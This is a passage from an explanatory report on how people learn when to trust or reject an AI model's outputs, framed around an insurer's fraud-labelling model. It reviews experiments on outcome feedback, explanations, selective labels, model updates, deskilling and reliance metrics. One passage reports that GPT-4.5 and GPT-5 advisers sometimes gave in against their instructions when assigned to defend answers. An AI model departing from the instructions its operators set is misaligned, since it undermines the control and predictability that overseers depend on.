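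Learning how often a model is wrong is much easier than learning which cases it gets wrong. After 100 verdicts, a handler's estimate of the model's overall accuracy will usually be within about 8 percentage points of the true figure. That is accurate enough to justify a novice following the labels, but it doesn't help anyone choose which labels to reject.

To learn where the errors are, the handler has to split the same 100 verdicts into smaller groups, whose results can easily be misleading by chance. If the model is right 80% of the time on each of five kinds of claim, and the handler sees 20 verdicts on each, there is about a 15% chance that the model will get 12 or fewer of the 20 right on at least one kind.

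### Learning whether an adviser is reliable

Jones, Wong and colleagues tested the easier kind of learning in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants in their four experiments first answered 30 hard two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. Undergraduates got about half of the questions right.

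Participants then received advice on five of these questions, usually in a conversation of up to five minutes, and could change their answers. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, that answer was always right, right half the time or never right, depending on the group. On the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's first answer, and the researchers counted how many participants it persuaded.

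In the first experiment, 123 undergraduates talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 undergraduates did the same without learning the answers. The fifth question was one they had felt unsure about, and the adviser was right about it half the time.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 undergraduates to get feedback or not. It also assigned them to have a conversation or see a one-line hint that named an answer without giving a reason. This time the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so anyone who switched answers was making a mistake.

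| Advice and fifth question | Adviser's record | Persuaded, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, person unsure | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Conversation, person unsure | Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Conversation, person unsure | Never right | 61% | 89% |
| Conversation, person sure and right | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, person sure and right | Never right | 21% | 48% |
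| Hint, person sure and right | Always right | 25% | 19% |
| Hint, person sure and right | Never right | 6% | 16% |

People who got feedback followed the adviser much more often if it had a good record. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Some people without feedback resisted false arguments on questions they felt sure about, but they were no more sceptical of the adviser afterwards.

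Even under these easy conditions, feedback did not always stop people from relying on a poor adviser. When they were unsure of their own answer, an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of them.

Feedback could also do harm. When an adviser with a perfect record gave wrong advice to people who were sure of the correct answer, 67% of those who had received feedback abandoned that answer, compared with 38% of those who had not. The people who received feedback had learned that the adviser was good, but they had no way to tell that it was wrong this time.

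They had good reason to switch. The adviser with the perfect record had disagreed with them twice before, and both times the feedback had shown that they were wrong despite feeling confident. Across the four experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. So people learned from feedback about their own reliability as well as the adviser's.

Conversations persuaded more people than hints, but on the main measure a good record helped both to a similar extent. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have learned only whether the adviser's answer was a good or bad sign, without building rapport with the adviser. This is relevant to the insurer because its labels are much more like hints than conversations.

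The fourth experiment compared language models with human advisers. Of the 386 participants, all adults in the United States, 263 made the decisions and the rest gave advice. Everyone who made decisions got feedback, and the advisers were right on either all or half of the first four questions. Across all the questions, decision-makers agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time.

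On the fifth question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. People may still pay attention to each other's records in other settings, because the human advisers here had to argue for whatever answer the researchers assigned them, and many did it badly. When arguing for a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. People may not give an adviser much credit for being right if the reason given is a bad one.

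Of the people who disagreed with GPT-5 on the first question, 83% also switched to its answer, before they had seen any record of its accuracy. Trust in the language model therefore started high, and the main effect of feedback was to lower that trust when the model was wrong.

These experiments show that people can notice within four questions that an adviser is getting everything right or everything wrong, if they are told the answers straight away. We can learn much less from them about ordinary models. An adviser that is right 80% of the time will get all four questions right 41% of the time, so four questions can't reliably distinguish it from a perfect one.

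The experiments also can't show whether people learn *where* an adviser fails, because the researchers decided when it would be wrong and gave its errors no pattern. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and most were undergraduates at one American university. Someone who uses a chatbot for months has far more experience to learn from, though usually much worse feedback.

### Whether feedback makes explanations useful

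If explanations help people sort cases into groups and feedback shows which groups contain the errors, the two should work better together than either does alone. Berger and colleagues found some support for this when they re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 review. They compared the 98 effects measured with outcome feedback to the 272 measured without it. A negative *g* again means that people with the AI did worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

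| Conditions | Number of effects | Hedges' *g* | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations, with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback was associated with an improvement of about 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94) when people saw explanations, but it made no clear difference when they did not.

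Berger and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation. None of the ten studies that gave feedback varied it, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The researchers adjusted for the original review's other study characteristics one at a time, and the direction of the result stayed the same. But the estimate in the most encouraging row comes from only 24 effects, and its interval includes zero.

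A randomised test suggests the opposite. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 1,511 people in total. Participants estimated how likely couples were to want a second date after speed dating, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some saw a bar chart of the features that most influenced the AI's estimates, either in general or for that couple. Half of the groups learned after each revision whether the couple had matched.

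The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its estimate. Feedback raised the weight by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It reduced errors by only about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment, and by an amount indistinguishable from zero in the second. Explanations didn't improve accuracy, with or without feedback.

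This is partly because feedback made people's reactions more extreme. The share of revisions that went past the AI's estimate rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. After advice that had made their estimate worse, people gave the AI less weight on the next couple of estimates. Someone who does this is reacting to the model's latest failure, which is weak evidence about the next case unless the two cases have something in common.

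This experiment doesn't rule out that combining feedback with explanations could help people learn about a model's errors. Each person saw only 12 couples with the AI's advice, including two for practice. The model was right about 79% of the time on new data, so a typical participant would have seen it fail two or three times, which is too few to find a pattern, however good the explanations.

### Error patterns that people can find

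An early experiment gave people many more chances to learn. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) built a game in which objects pass along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin labels each one as defective or not. The player either accepts Marvin's label or presses a button that supplies the correct one. Accepting a correct label earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and pressing the button earns nothing.

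With these payments, accepting is worthwhile only when Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right. If a model is right exactly 80% of the time, a player who knows only that figure can't expect to earn anything. The researchers also generated the rule for defects at random, so players would focus on learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

Players did learn. In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The player first worked out that it failed on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually realised that the colour didn't matter. Most of the player's mistakes came in the first 45 rounds.

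Simple patterns were easier to learn. Players earned less when Marvin's errors followed two rules, such as "red squares and small circles", than when they followed one. They also earned less when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible patterns to consider.

Consistency mattered too. The table shows how players did when Marvin's errors matched the pattern only loosely.

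| Marvin's error rate on objects that fit the pattern | Error rate on other objects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0% | Players improved over time |
| 70% | 0% | Players improved, but many were slow to trust Marvin |
| 85% | 15% | Players hardly improved, and only about half chose the better action |

Players could cope if Marvin was sometimes right where they expected it to fail, but had much more trouble if it also failed where they expected it to be right. The payments may explain part of this. In the last row, accepting Marvin's answer on the other objects earned only 1 cent on average, so players had little reason to stop pressing the button. The results may also overstate people's ability to learn, because Bansal and colleagues hired 25 players for each condition and excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless ones.

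The error pattern in the insurer's model is much fainter than any of these. The model is wrong on 40% of water claims and 15% of the others, whereas players failed to learn a contrast of 85% to 15%. A claim file also has far more features than a coloured shape. Handlers are therefore unlikely to discover the model's weakness on water claims just by reading verdicts, even hundreds of them.

Bansal and colleagues recommend that an organisation choosing between two models with similar accuracy prefer the one whose errors are easier to predict. It may even be worth giving up a little accuracy for more predictable errors. They also suggest giving people a running record of the errors seen, so that they don't have to remember them.

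### Telling people where the model is weak

If handlers can't find the pattern themselves, the insurer can look for it in the records and tell them. There is some evidence that this works. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) report that explaining an AI's weaknesses helped people who were using it to control a changing process. But the earlier test of written descriptions of a language model's errors had mixed results.

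Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, used software to find where a model was more likely to be wrong. They trained a model to predict whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, and it was right 80% of the time. They then trained a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions, to predict when the first model would be wrong. Each branch of the tree ended in a group of similar people, and the screen showed the model's accuracy for that group.

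In the experiment, 272 people judged 10 practice cases and 40 paid ones, and got feedback after every decision. A control group had no AI. The others saw the AI's predictions, either alone or with its overall accuracy, its confidence score or its accuracy for similar people.

Both the AI's confidence score and its accuracy for similar people improved people's decisions by helping them tell when to follow the AI. Accuracy for similar people seemed to help slightly more. The researchers had chosen cases where the two figures were always on the same side of 80%, so this small advantage presumably came from how the screen presented the information. Accuracy for similar people may be easier to understand than an abstract score.

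The warnings were far from perfect. The AI was wrong on 8 of the 40 cases, and by design the figure on the screen was reassuringly high for 4 of them. The decision tree predicted errors with only 66% accuracy, on data where guessing would have scored 50%.

An insurer could copy this method but should train the tree on claims that were not used to train the model. Behzad and colleagues used the same data for both. A model makes fewer errors on cases it was trained on (10% here, compared with 20% on new ones), and it may make them on different kinds of cases. The insurer could then tell handlers before they start that the model is right on about 60% of water claims and 85% of others, and use later verdicts to check that this is still true.

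### Late, wrong and missing outcomes

In all of these experiments, any feedback people got was quick and reliable. Jones and colleagues think such feedback is the exception in real life. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice on diet or investments may wait years for the result. A failed job application could have many causes besides the chatbot's advice on the cover letter, and some historical or personal questions never get a definite answer.

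#### Delay

In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied how people learn when a result follows a series of decisions. In a naval game, players divided five aircraft between attack and defence once a minute for up to seven minutes. One AI adviser suggested how many to send to attack, and another suggested how many to send to defend. Players saw their score at the end of each game. The researchers analysed six games from each of 26 players.

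The timing of the defence had the largest effect on the score. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser recommended sending several immediately. After a bad game, players who kept the same defensive strategy often delayed their attack instead, which affected the score much less. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser.

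The experiment doesn't show that delayed feedback was the cause, though that is a plausible reading. No group got immediate feedback on each decision, and the screen showed a running score during the game. The players may instead have found it hard to judge two advisers at once.

A claims handler faces a simpler problem, because each verdict belongs to one claim. But if the verdict arrives six months later, the handler will probably have forgotten the claim and the label the model gave it. They then learn the correct answer but not whether the model was wrong. The insurer can avoid this by saving the label and the handler's decision, and showing both with the verdict.

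#### Wrong verdicts

Investigators make mistakes too. Suppose they reach the wrong verdict on one claim in ten, whatever the model's label. If the model is wrong on 20 claims and right on 80, their verdicts expose 18 of the 20 errors but also contradict 8 of the 80 correct labels. The handler then sees 26 apparent errors, nearly a third of which are correct labels.

This makes any pattern in the model's errors harder to see. The model's apparent error rate becomes 42% on water claims and 22% on the others, so a real difference of 25 points looks like 20. Apparent errors also end up scattered across claims where the model did well, and players of the assembly line game found scattered errors the hardest to deal with.

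Investigators' mistakes are worse when they match the model's. An investigator who sees the label "fraud" before starting may interpret the evidence to fit it. If the label is wrong, the verdict will then hide the model's error. The insurer should keep the labels from its investigators, at least for the claims it uses as feedback.

#### Outcomes seen for only one choice

Most insurers don't investigate claims they have already decided to pay. This selective labels problem, which also affected the bail trial, limits what handlers can learn.

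Suppose the handler follows every label and the insurer investigates only the 50 claims it refuses. The investigations find that 40 of these claims were fraudulent and 10 were honest. Nobody discovers the 10 fraudulent claims that the model labelled "honest". Every error the handler hears about is a false alarm, so they may learn to doubt the label "fraud" but will never learn to doubt the label "honest".

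A very poor model can look excellent under these conditions. If a model flags only 20 claims and all 20 are fraudulent, its feedback record will be perfect, even though it missed the other 30 fraudulent claims.

The handler's own mistakes can last too. Suppose a handler decides after a few false alarms that the model is bad at theft claims, and starts paying the theft claims it flags. If the handler is wrong about the model, they won't learn that from a verdict, because nobody investigates those claims any more.

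The best remedy is to investigate a random sample of paid claims. If the insurer picked 20 of the 50 at random, it would find about four of the ten missed frauds, and could estimate how many it was missing overall. This costs money, but an insurer can choose to do it, whereas a court can't release defendants at random to see which of them reoffend.

### When an update moves the errors

Even perfect feedback teaches people only about the model they have been using, which the insurer may replace. Bansal and colleagues summarise their companion paper, which found that a more accurate model can make joint performance worse if it fails on cases where people had learned to trust the old one. They call an update backward compatible to the extent that the new model is right on the cases the old one got right.

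The handler who used to be a plumber has learned to decide the water claims without the model and to follow it on all other claims. The insurer then installs a new model that is right on 84 claims instead of 80.

| Kind of claim | Handler right | Old model right | New model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water damage (20) | 18 | 12 | 19 |
| Theft (20) | 13 | 17 | 10 |
| Other (60) | 39 | 51 | 55 |
| Total (100) | 70 | 80 | 84 |

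With the old model, the handler scored 86. If the handler works the same way with the new model, the score falls to 83, even though the model has improved. A handler who knew that the weakness had moved would follow the new model on water claims, decide theft claims without it, and score 87.

Handlers don't have to learn this from scratch. An investigator's verdict is about the claim, so it remains valid when the model changes. Before the switch, the insurer can run the new model on old claims with known verdicts, find where it makes errors, and tell the handlers. The insurer should again leave out any claims the developers used for training.

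People who use a chatbot usually can't do this, and they may not notice that anything has changed. For example, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before the fourth advice experiment, so the researchers switched to GPT-5. Across all four experiments, the language models gave in, against their instructions, in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where they had to defend a true one. Someone who had used GPT-4.5 for long enough could have learned that when it gave in, its first answer was almost certainly wrong, and might also have come to trust it more when it held firm. GPT-5 never gave in in 702 conversations, so holding firm no longer indicated that an answer was more likely to be true.

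People may also be slow to notice an improvement. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a notice from a research centre at Paderborn University, describes an experiment in which participants trusted an AI less as its advice got worse, and did not fully regain that trust when the quality of the advice recovered. If handlers react the same way, fixing a fault in the model won't be enough to make them follow it again. The insurer will also have to show them verdicts from after the repair.

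## Check whether the decider learns the task itself

A handler who has learned where one model makes errors may have to relearn this after an update. Learning more about fraud itself would be more useful, because that knowledge would still apply with a new model or no model.

To find out whether handlers have learned this, the insurer has to take the labels away. If the handler who scored 70 before seeing the labels still scores 70 without them a year later, the handler's grasp of *f* has not improved, however high the score was in between. A score of 76 would be encouraging, but a year of practice alone might have produced it, so the insurer also needs to test some handlers who never saw the labels.

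### Learning a model's patterns

People could learn from a model that uses a pattern they haven't noticed, such as the word "Chicago" in fake hotel reviews. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tested whether people could learn such patterns well enough to use them unaided. They used 800 genuine reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones that online workers had written. A simple model that adds up weights for individual words correctly classified 86% of the reviews it wasn't trained on.

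Some participants read guidelines from scientific papers, for example that genuine reviews include more detail about the room and its location. Others judged ten example reviews. After each one, they saw the correct answer, the model's prediction and the ten words that most influenced that prediction, in red if they suggested a fake and in green if they didn't. Another group got both guidelines and examples, and a control group got no training.

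All 480 participants then judged 20 new reviews without help. Those who had taken a tutorial were right about 60% of the time. They did better than the control group, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of the five tutorials. Only 2 of the 480 participants beat the model.

In a second experiment, people took a tutorial and then also saw the coloured words on the new reviews. Their accuracy rose above 70%, so the patterns were useful, but people struggled to apply them from memory. A third experiment compared the simple model with BERT, which was more accurate (91%). People did better with highlights from the simple model, so the most accurate model may not be the best one for teaching people.

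Interviews with 16 students suggest why the tutorials taught so little. Of the 12 who saw examples, seven only memorised words or matched patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". All 12 were confused about why the words mattered, and they made up reasons to help them remember. Even so, 74% of the people who took a tutorial in the first experiment called it useful.

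People who learn this way still learn the model's version of the task. Chen and colleagues argue that someone without task intuition can't learn more about the task from the outputs of *g* than *g* itself captures. These tutorials also showed correct answers, which could have exposed the model's mistakes, but the model happened to be right on every example.

A quirk of the data is even harder to notice than a mistake, because relying on it makes the model more accurate on that data. All the test reviews came from the same collection, so someone who had memorised "Chicago" as a cue would appear to have learned about deception. Lai and colleagues point out that in a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" could be a specific comparison, and a person might recognise this when the model fails to.

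The same could happen with insurance. Suppose one gang committed most of last year's frauds and always sent photographs in an unusual file format. The model learns to flag that format, and handlers learn from the model to suspect it. After the police arrest the gang, the handlers will still suspect honest people whose old cameras use the format. To catch this, the insurer should test its handlers on claims from a different year or region.

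### An explanation without the answer

Most deciders don't take a tutorial, so if they learn about the task, they learn while making decisions. Researchers call this incidental learning. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested it by asking people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre.

Each participant answered three questions on each of eight facts, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. One question measured what they already knew, another came with help, and the last tested them without help. The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved:

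(later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

Someone who improved from 50% to 67% would therefore score 0.34. (For people who got worse, the researchers divided by the first score instead.) The last column of the table shows how much people learned in the same experiment when they were told only whether their answer was right.

| Help from the AI | Improvement with the help | Learning | Learning from "right" or "wrong" alone |
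|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Same, after the person's own answer | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three displays improved decisions at the time, but people learned from the AI only when it gave an explanation without a recommendation. A second sample gave the same result. Asking people to answer first can reduce over-reliance, but it did not improve learning here. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who see a recommendation can accept or reject it without thinking about the explanation, while people who see only the explanation have to work out which meal the fact about avocados favours.

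People learned about as much (0.32 to 0.35) when they answered alone and then saw the correct result with the same explanation. An insurer could do this by having investigators add a one-sentence explanation to each verdict.

The AI in these experiments was simulated and always right, and its explanations were true facts about food. They conveyed *f* directly, unlike a list of the features that influenced a model. If a real model's explanations were sometimes false, people who thought hard about them might learn the falsehoods. The experiments took only a few minutes and tested people immediately, so they can't show how long the learning lasts. The layout drew more attention to the explanation when it appeared alone, which may account for some of the difference.

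### Verification Learning Theory

*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) proposes that people learn from an AI-assisted task mainly by checking the evidence themselves. The theory covers people who judge whether evidence supports a statement, see an assistant's answer, and then always read a correct explanation from another source.

Suppose the statement is that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, but the only trial studied trained athletes. The assistant answers that the evidence is insufficient. A person can copy this answer or check whether the trial studied the people the statement is about. Someone who checks is practising a rule that also applies to claims about medicines and reading apps.

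In the theory, whether people check depends on how reliable they think the assistant is. They start from what they were told and update it as they see more answers:

perceived reliability = (*κ* × stated reliability + *m*) / (*κ* + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of answers seen, *m* is how many were right, and *κ* is the weight of the original statement, measured in answers. The original warning has less effect as someone sees more answers. If they hear that the assistant is right 80% of the time, give that statement the weight of 10 answers, and then see 24 correct answers in a row, their estimate rises to 94%.

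The chance that the person checks the evidence is

*T* + (1 − *T*) × *h*

where *T* is 1 if the task can't be done without a check and 0 if copying is enough. The quantity *h* lies between 0 and 1. It falls as perceived reliability or the effort of checking rises, and rises with the person's confidence in their own judgment.

Each check strengthens the person's memory of the rule by one unit, even if they reach the wrong answer. Reading the explanation without checking adds only a small fraction of a unit. The memory fades between uses, but lasts longer if the uses are spread out. Months later, the person judges a new statement better if they still remember the rule.

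So an assistant that is always right may teach people less than one that sometimes errs, which Trattner calls the accuracy paradox. The table gives typical results from a simulation of the theory, with a test 90 days after practice.

| Practice | Cases checked | Later unaided accuracy, compared with the top row |
|---|---|---|
| Always-right assistant, copying possible | 16% | – |
| Said to err but never does, copying possible | 40% | +2.4 points |
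| Errs as often as stated, copying possible | 57% | +3.6 points |
| Always-right assistant, task requires a check | 100% | +5.8 points |

Trattner collected no data, so these figures show what the theory implies but can't confirm it. Some parts of the theory have experimental support. Earlier researchers found that people check an automated aid more after experiencing its failures, and that what people learn lasts longer when they space out their practice. The meal experiments are also consistent with the idea that people learn little from copying an answer.

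The central claim, that a check teaches the same amount whatever prompted it, is still a prediction. If it is right, whether people trust the assistant shouldn't matter once a task requires a check. But doubt might make people check more carefully, and the two explanations predict such similar results that ruling out even a two-point effect of doubt would take about 530 people per group. The gains also depend on people learning little from explanations they read without checking. If such reading taught 60% as much as a check, the 5.8-point gain would shrink to about 1 point.

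An insurer could still try requiring a check by asking handlers both whether a claim is fraudulent and which fact in the file would change that answer if it were different. Handlers can't copy the second answer from the label. However, the theory assumes correct feedback after every case and doesn't cover what happens to skills that people already have.

### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

Some experts do seem to have learned from a system better than they are. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

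The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero find the best move in new positions, and if it matched AlphaZero's games better than human games. These filters removed about 98% of the patterns. In one that remained, White provokes a small pawn weakness that makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later.

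Each grandmaster first solved puzzles alone, then studied AlphaZero's intended play for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody named or described the ideas to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. They did better on 8 of the 13 ideas, the same on 3 and worse on 2. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from easier puzzles or from their realising that the answers would be surprising. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

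"Solved" here means choosing AlphaZero's move, so the grandmasters were also learning *g*. This is less of a problem in chess, because AlphaZero plays so much better than they do. They could also analyse its lines move by move and see why they worked, unlike the students who memorised "Chicago". A handler who is right 70% of the time and learns from a model that is right 80% of the time has less to gain than the grandmasters did, and is exposed to more mistakes that they could learn from the model.

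### Losing skill

A decider could also get worse at the task. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. It compares colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

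The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of such a loss. It warns that the study wasn't randomised, so seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain the drop.

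A later trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors as they performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
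| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. They still seemed to find more after the AI was taken away, but this was because three of the doctors with lower detection rates did few procedures in the last phase. The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each procedure. The trial therefore showed no sign that these doctors had learned from the AI or lost skill.

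Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any loss may have been temporary. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, and may never have come to depend on it. With so few doctors, the trial could have missed a moderate loss.

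*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance among doctors who trained with AI. But the study compared only six doctors, so individual differences in ability could explain the result.

### What separates learning from loss

Experiments outside medicine suggest that how much people learn depends on whether they use AI to get answers or to understand the task. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes experiments with opposite results. Software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz, and in a set of trials with 1,222 people, AI lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. But in another experiment, access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations,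 and most of the gain remained a week later.

In each case, the people who did better afterwards tended to have asked for explanations or hints, or otherwise engaged with the material, instead of having the AI do the work. But they chose how to use the AI, so they may have been keener learners. A randomised experiment in high-school mathematics, which Trattner cites, is more convincing. Students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam than those who practised without one, and a version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this problem.

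Part of the loss may come from doing less of the work. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students without AI spent nearly twice as long on one task as those with it. Two days later, 41% of the students who had used AI couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others.

These results are mostly about failing to gain a skill. The evidence that experts lose a skill they already have is much more limited, so an insurer should measure this itself. If ten handlers each decide 100 claims without labels before the insurer introduces the system, and another 100 a year later, the change in their average score will have a margin of error of about 4 points, small enough to detect a drop like the one in Poland. For a single handler, the margin would be about 13 points, too wide to tell whether that person has improved or declined.

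## Test whether people have learned about errors or only follow the model

Testing handlers without the model's labels shows whether they have become better or worse at judging claims, but not whether they have learned where the model goes wrong. To find that out, the insurer has to look at which labels they accept and which they reject.

### Why a higher score is ambiguous

The handler in the claims example scores 70 alone and 76 with the model's labels on screen. They may have learned to spot some of the model's errors, or they may only be copying labels from a model that is right more often than they are. Because fraud detection is a discovery task, the final score is consistent with both explanations, which is known as an identification problem.

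Three handlers could all score 76 in very different ways.

| Handler | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Score | Score expected from accepting as many labels at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts nearly everything | 75 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 76 | 76.4 |
| Claims example | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 76 | 72.8 |
| Rejects many labels | 60 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76 | 58.4 |

The last column uses a formula from Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. Suppose a person accepts a share *A* of the labels but can't tell right ones from wrong ones. They will accept the same share of each, so if the model's accuracy is *m*, their expected accuracy is

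*A* × *m* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *m*)

The handler in the claims example accepted 88 of 100 labels. Accepting 88% of both the correct and the incorrect labels would give 70.4 correct acceptances and 2.4 correct rejections, a total of 72.8 correct decisions. The handler made 76, so telling incorrect labels from correct ones added 3.2 correct decisions. The first handler in the table has the same score but did no better than someone rejecting six labels at random.

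The number of labels accepted also isn't enough to tell whether a handler has learned about the model's errors. Someone who accepts 88 labels could score as low as 68, if all 12 rejected labels were right, or as high as 92, if all 12 were wrong. The insurer needs to know both how many labels the handler accepted and how many of those were right.

A recent experiment shows that a better score is easy to misread. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI gave everyone a verdict, which was right 75% of the time. Some also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, some saw written explanations, and some saw both. The table compares the simplest display with the fullest, and its last column applies the formula to the published figures.

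| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Final accuracy | Accuracy expected from accepting at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% | 57% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations too | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% | 62% |

The fuller display raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, but people would have gained about 4.6 of those points by accepting more advice at random. They rejected less of the wrong advice. Even with the fuller display, their average accuracy was below the AI's 75%. Mishra and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but their main measure, "appropriate reliance", was the share of correct final decisions. A reader who saw only that measure could conclude that the display had taught people when to trust the AI.

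### What a first answer adds

Even the 3.2 claims don't prove that the handler has learned anything about the model. A handler who never looks at the labels can also beat the formula. If this handler is right on 70 claims, with errors independent of the model's, their answers match 56 of the 80 right labels and 6 of the 20 wrong ones. Matching 62 labels at random would give a score of 57.2, so this handler beats the formula by 12.8 claims.

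If the insurer records handlers' answers before showing them the label, it can separate what they already knew from how they used the label. Suppose the handler in the claims example also makes errors independently of the model, and always keeps an answer that the model agrees with. Their first answers then differ from the model's on 38 claims.

| First answers | Claims | Handler switches to the label | Handler keeps the first answer |
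|---|---|---|---|
| Handler wrong, model right | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| Handler right, model wrong | 14 | 10 | 4 |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies and describes two measures based on these rows. *Relative AI reliance*, which ten of the studies use, is the share of cases in the first row where the person switches, here 16 of 24 (67%). *Relative self-reliance*, which nine use, is the share of cases in the second row where the person doesn't switch, here 4 of 14 (29%).

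If someone switches at random, the two shares add up to 100% on average, however often they switch. Here they add up to 95%, so the handler was no better than chance at deciding which disagreements to give way on, and the 3.2 claims came from what the handler already knew about fraud. A total well above 100% would show that the handler could tell which disagreements to give way on, but not how they could tell.

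It also matters whether a handler switches at the wrong rate or on the wrong claims. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two losses using a hypothetical rational decider who switches as often as the real person but always on the best cases. The gap between the real person and this decider is the loss from switching on the wrong cases. The loss from switching too often or too rarely is the gap between this decider and a rational one who can switch any number of times.

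Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), who had people answer LSAT questions with an AI's help and suspected that they relied on it too much when they saw explanations. Guo and colleagues agree that people accepted the AI's answers too often, but found that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which answers to accept, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have helped little. Their main calculation exaggerates the loss from misjudging because it lets the rational decider learn the answer to each question, but they reached the same conclusion with a coarser version.

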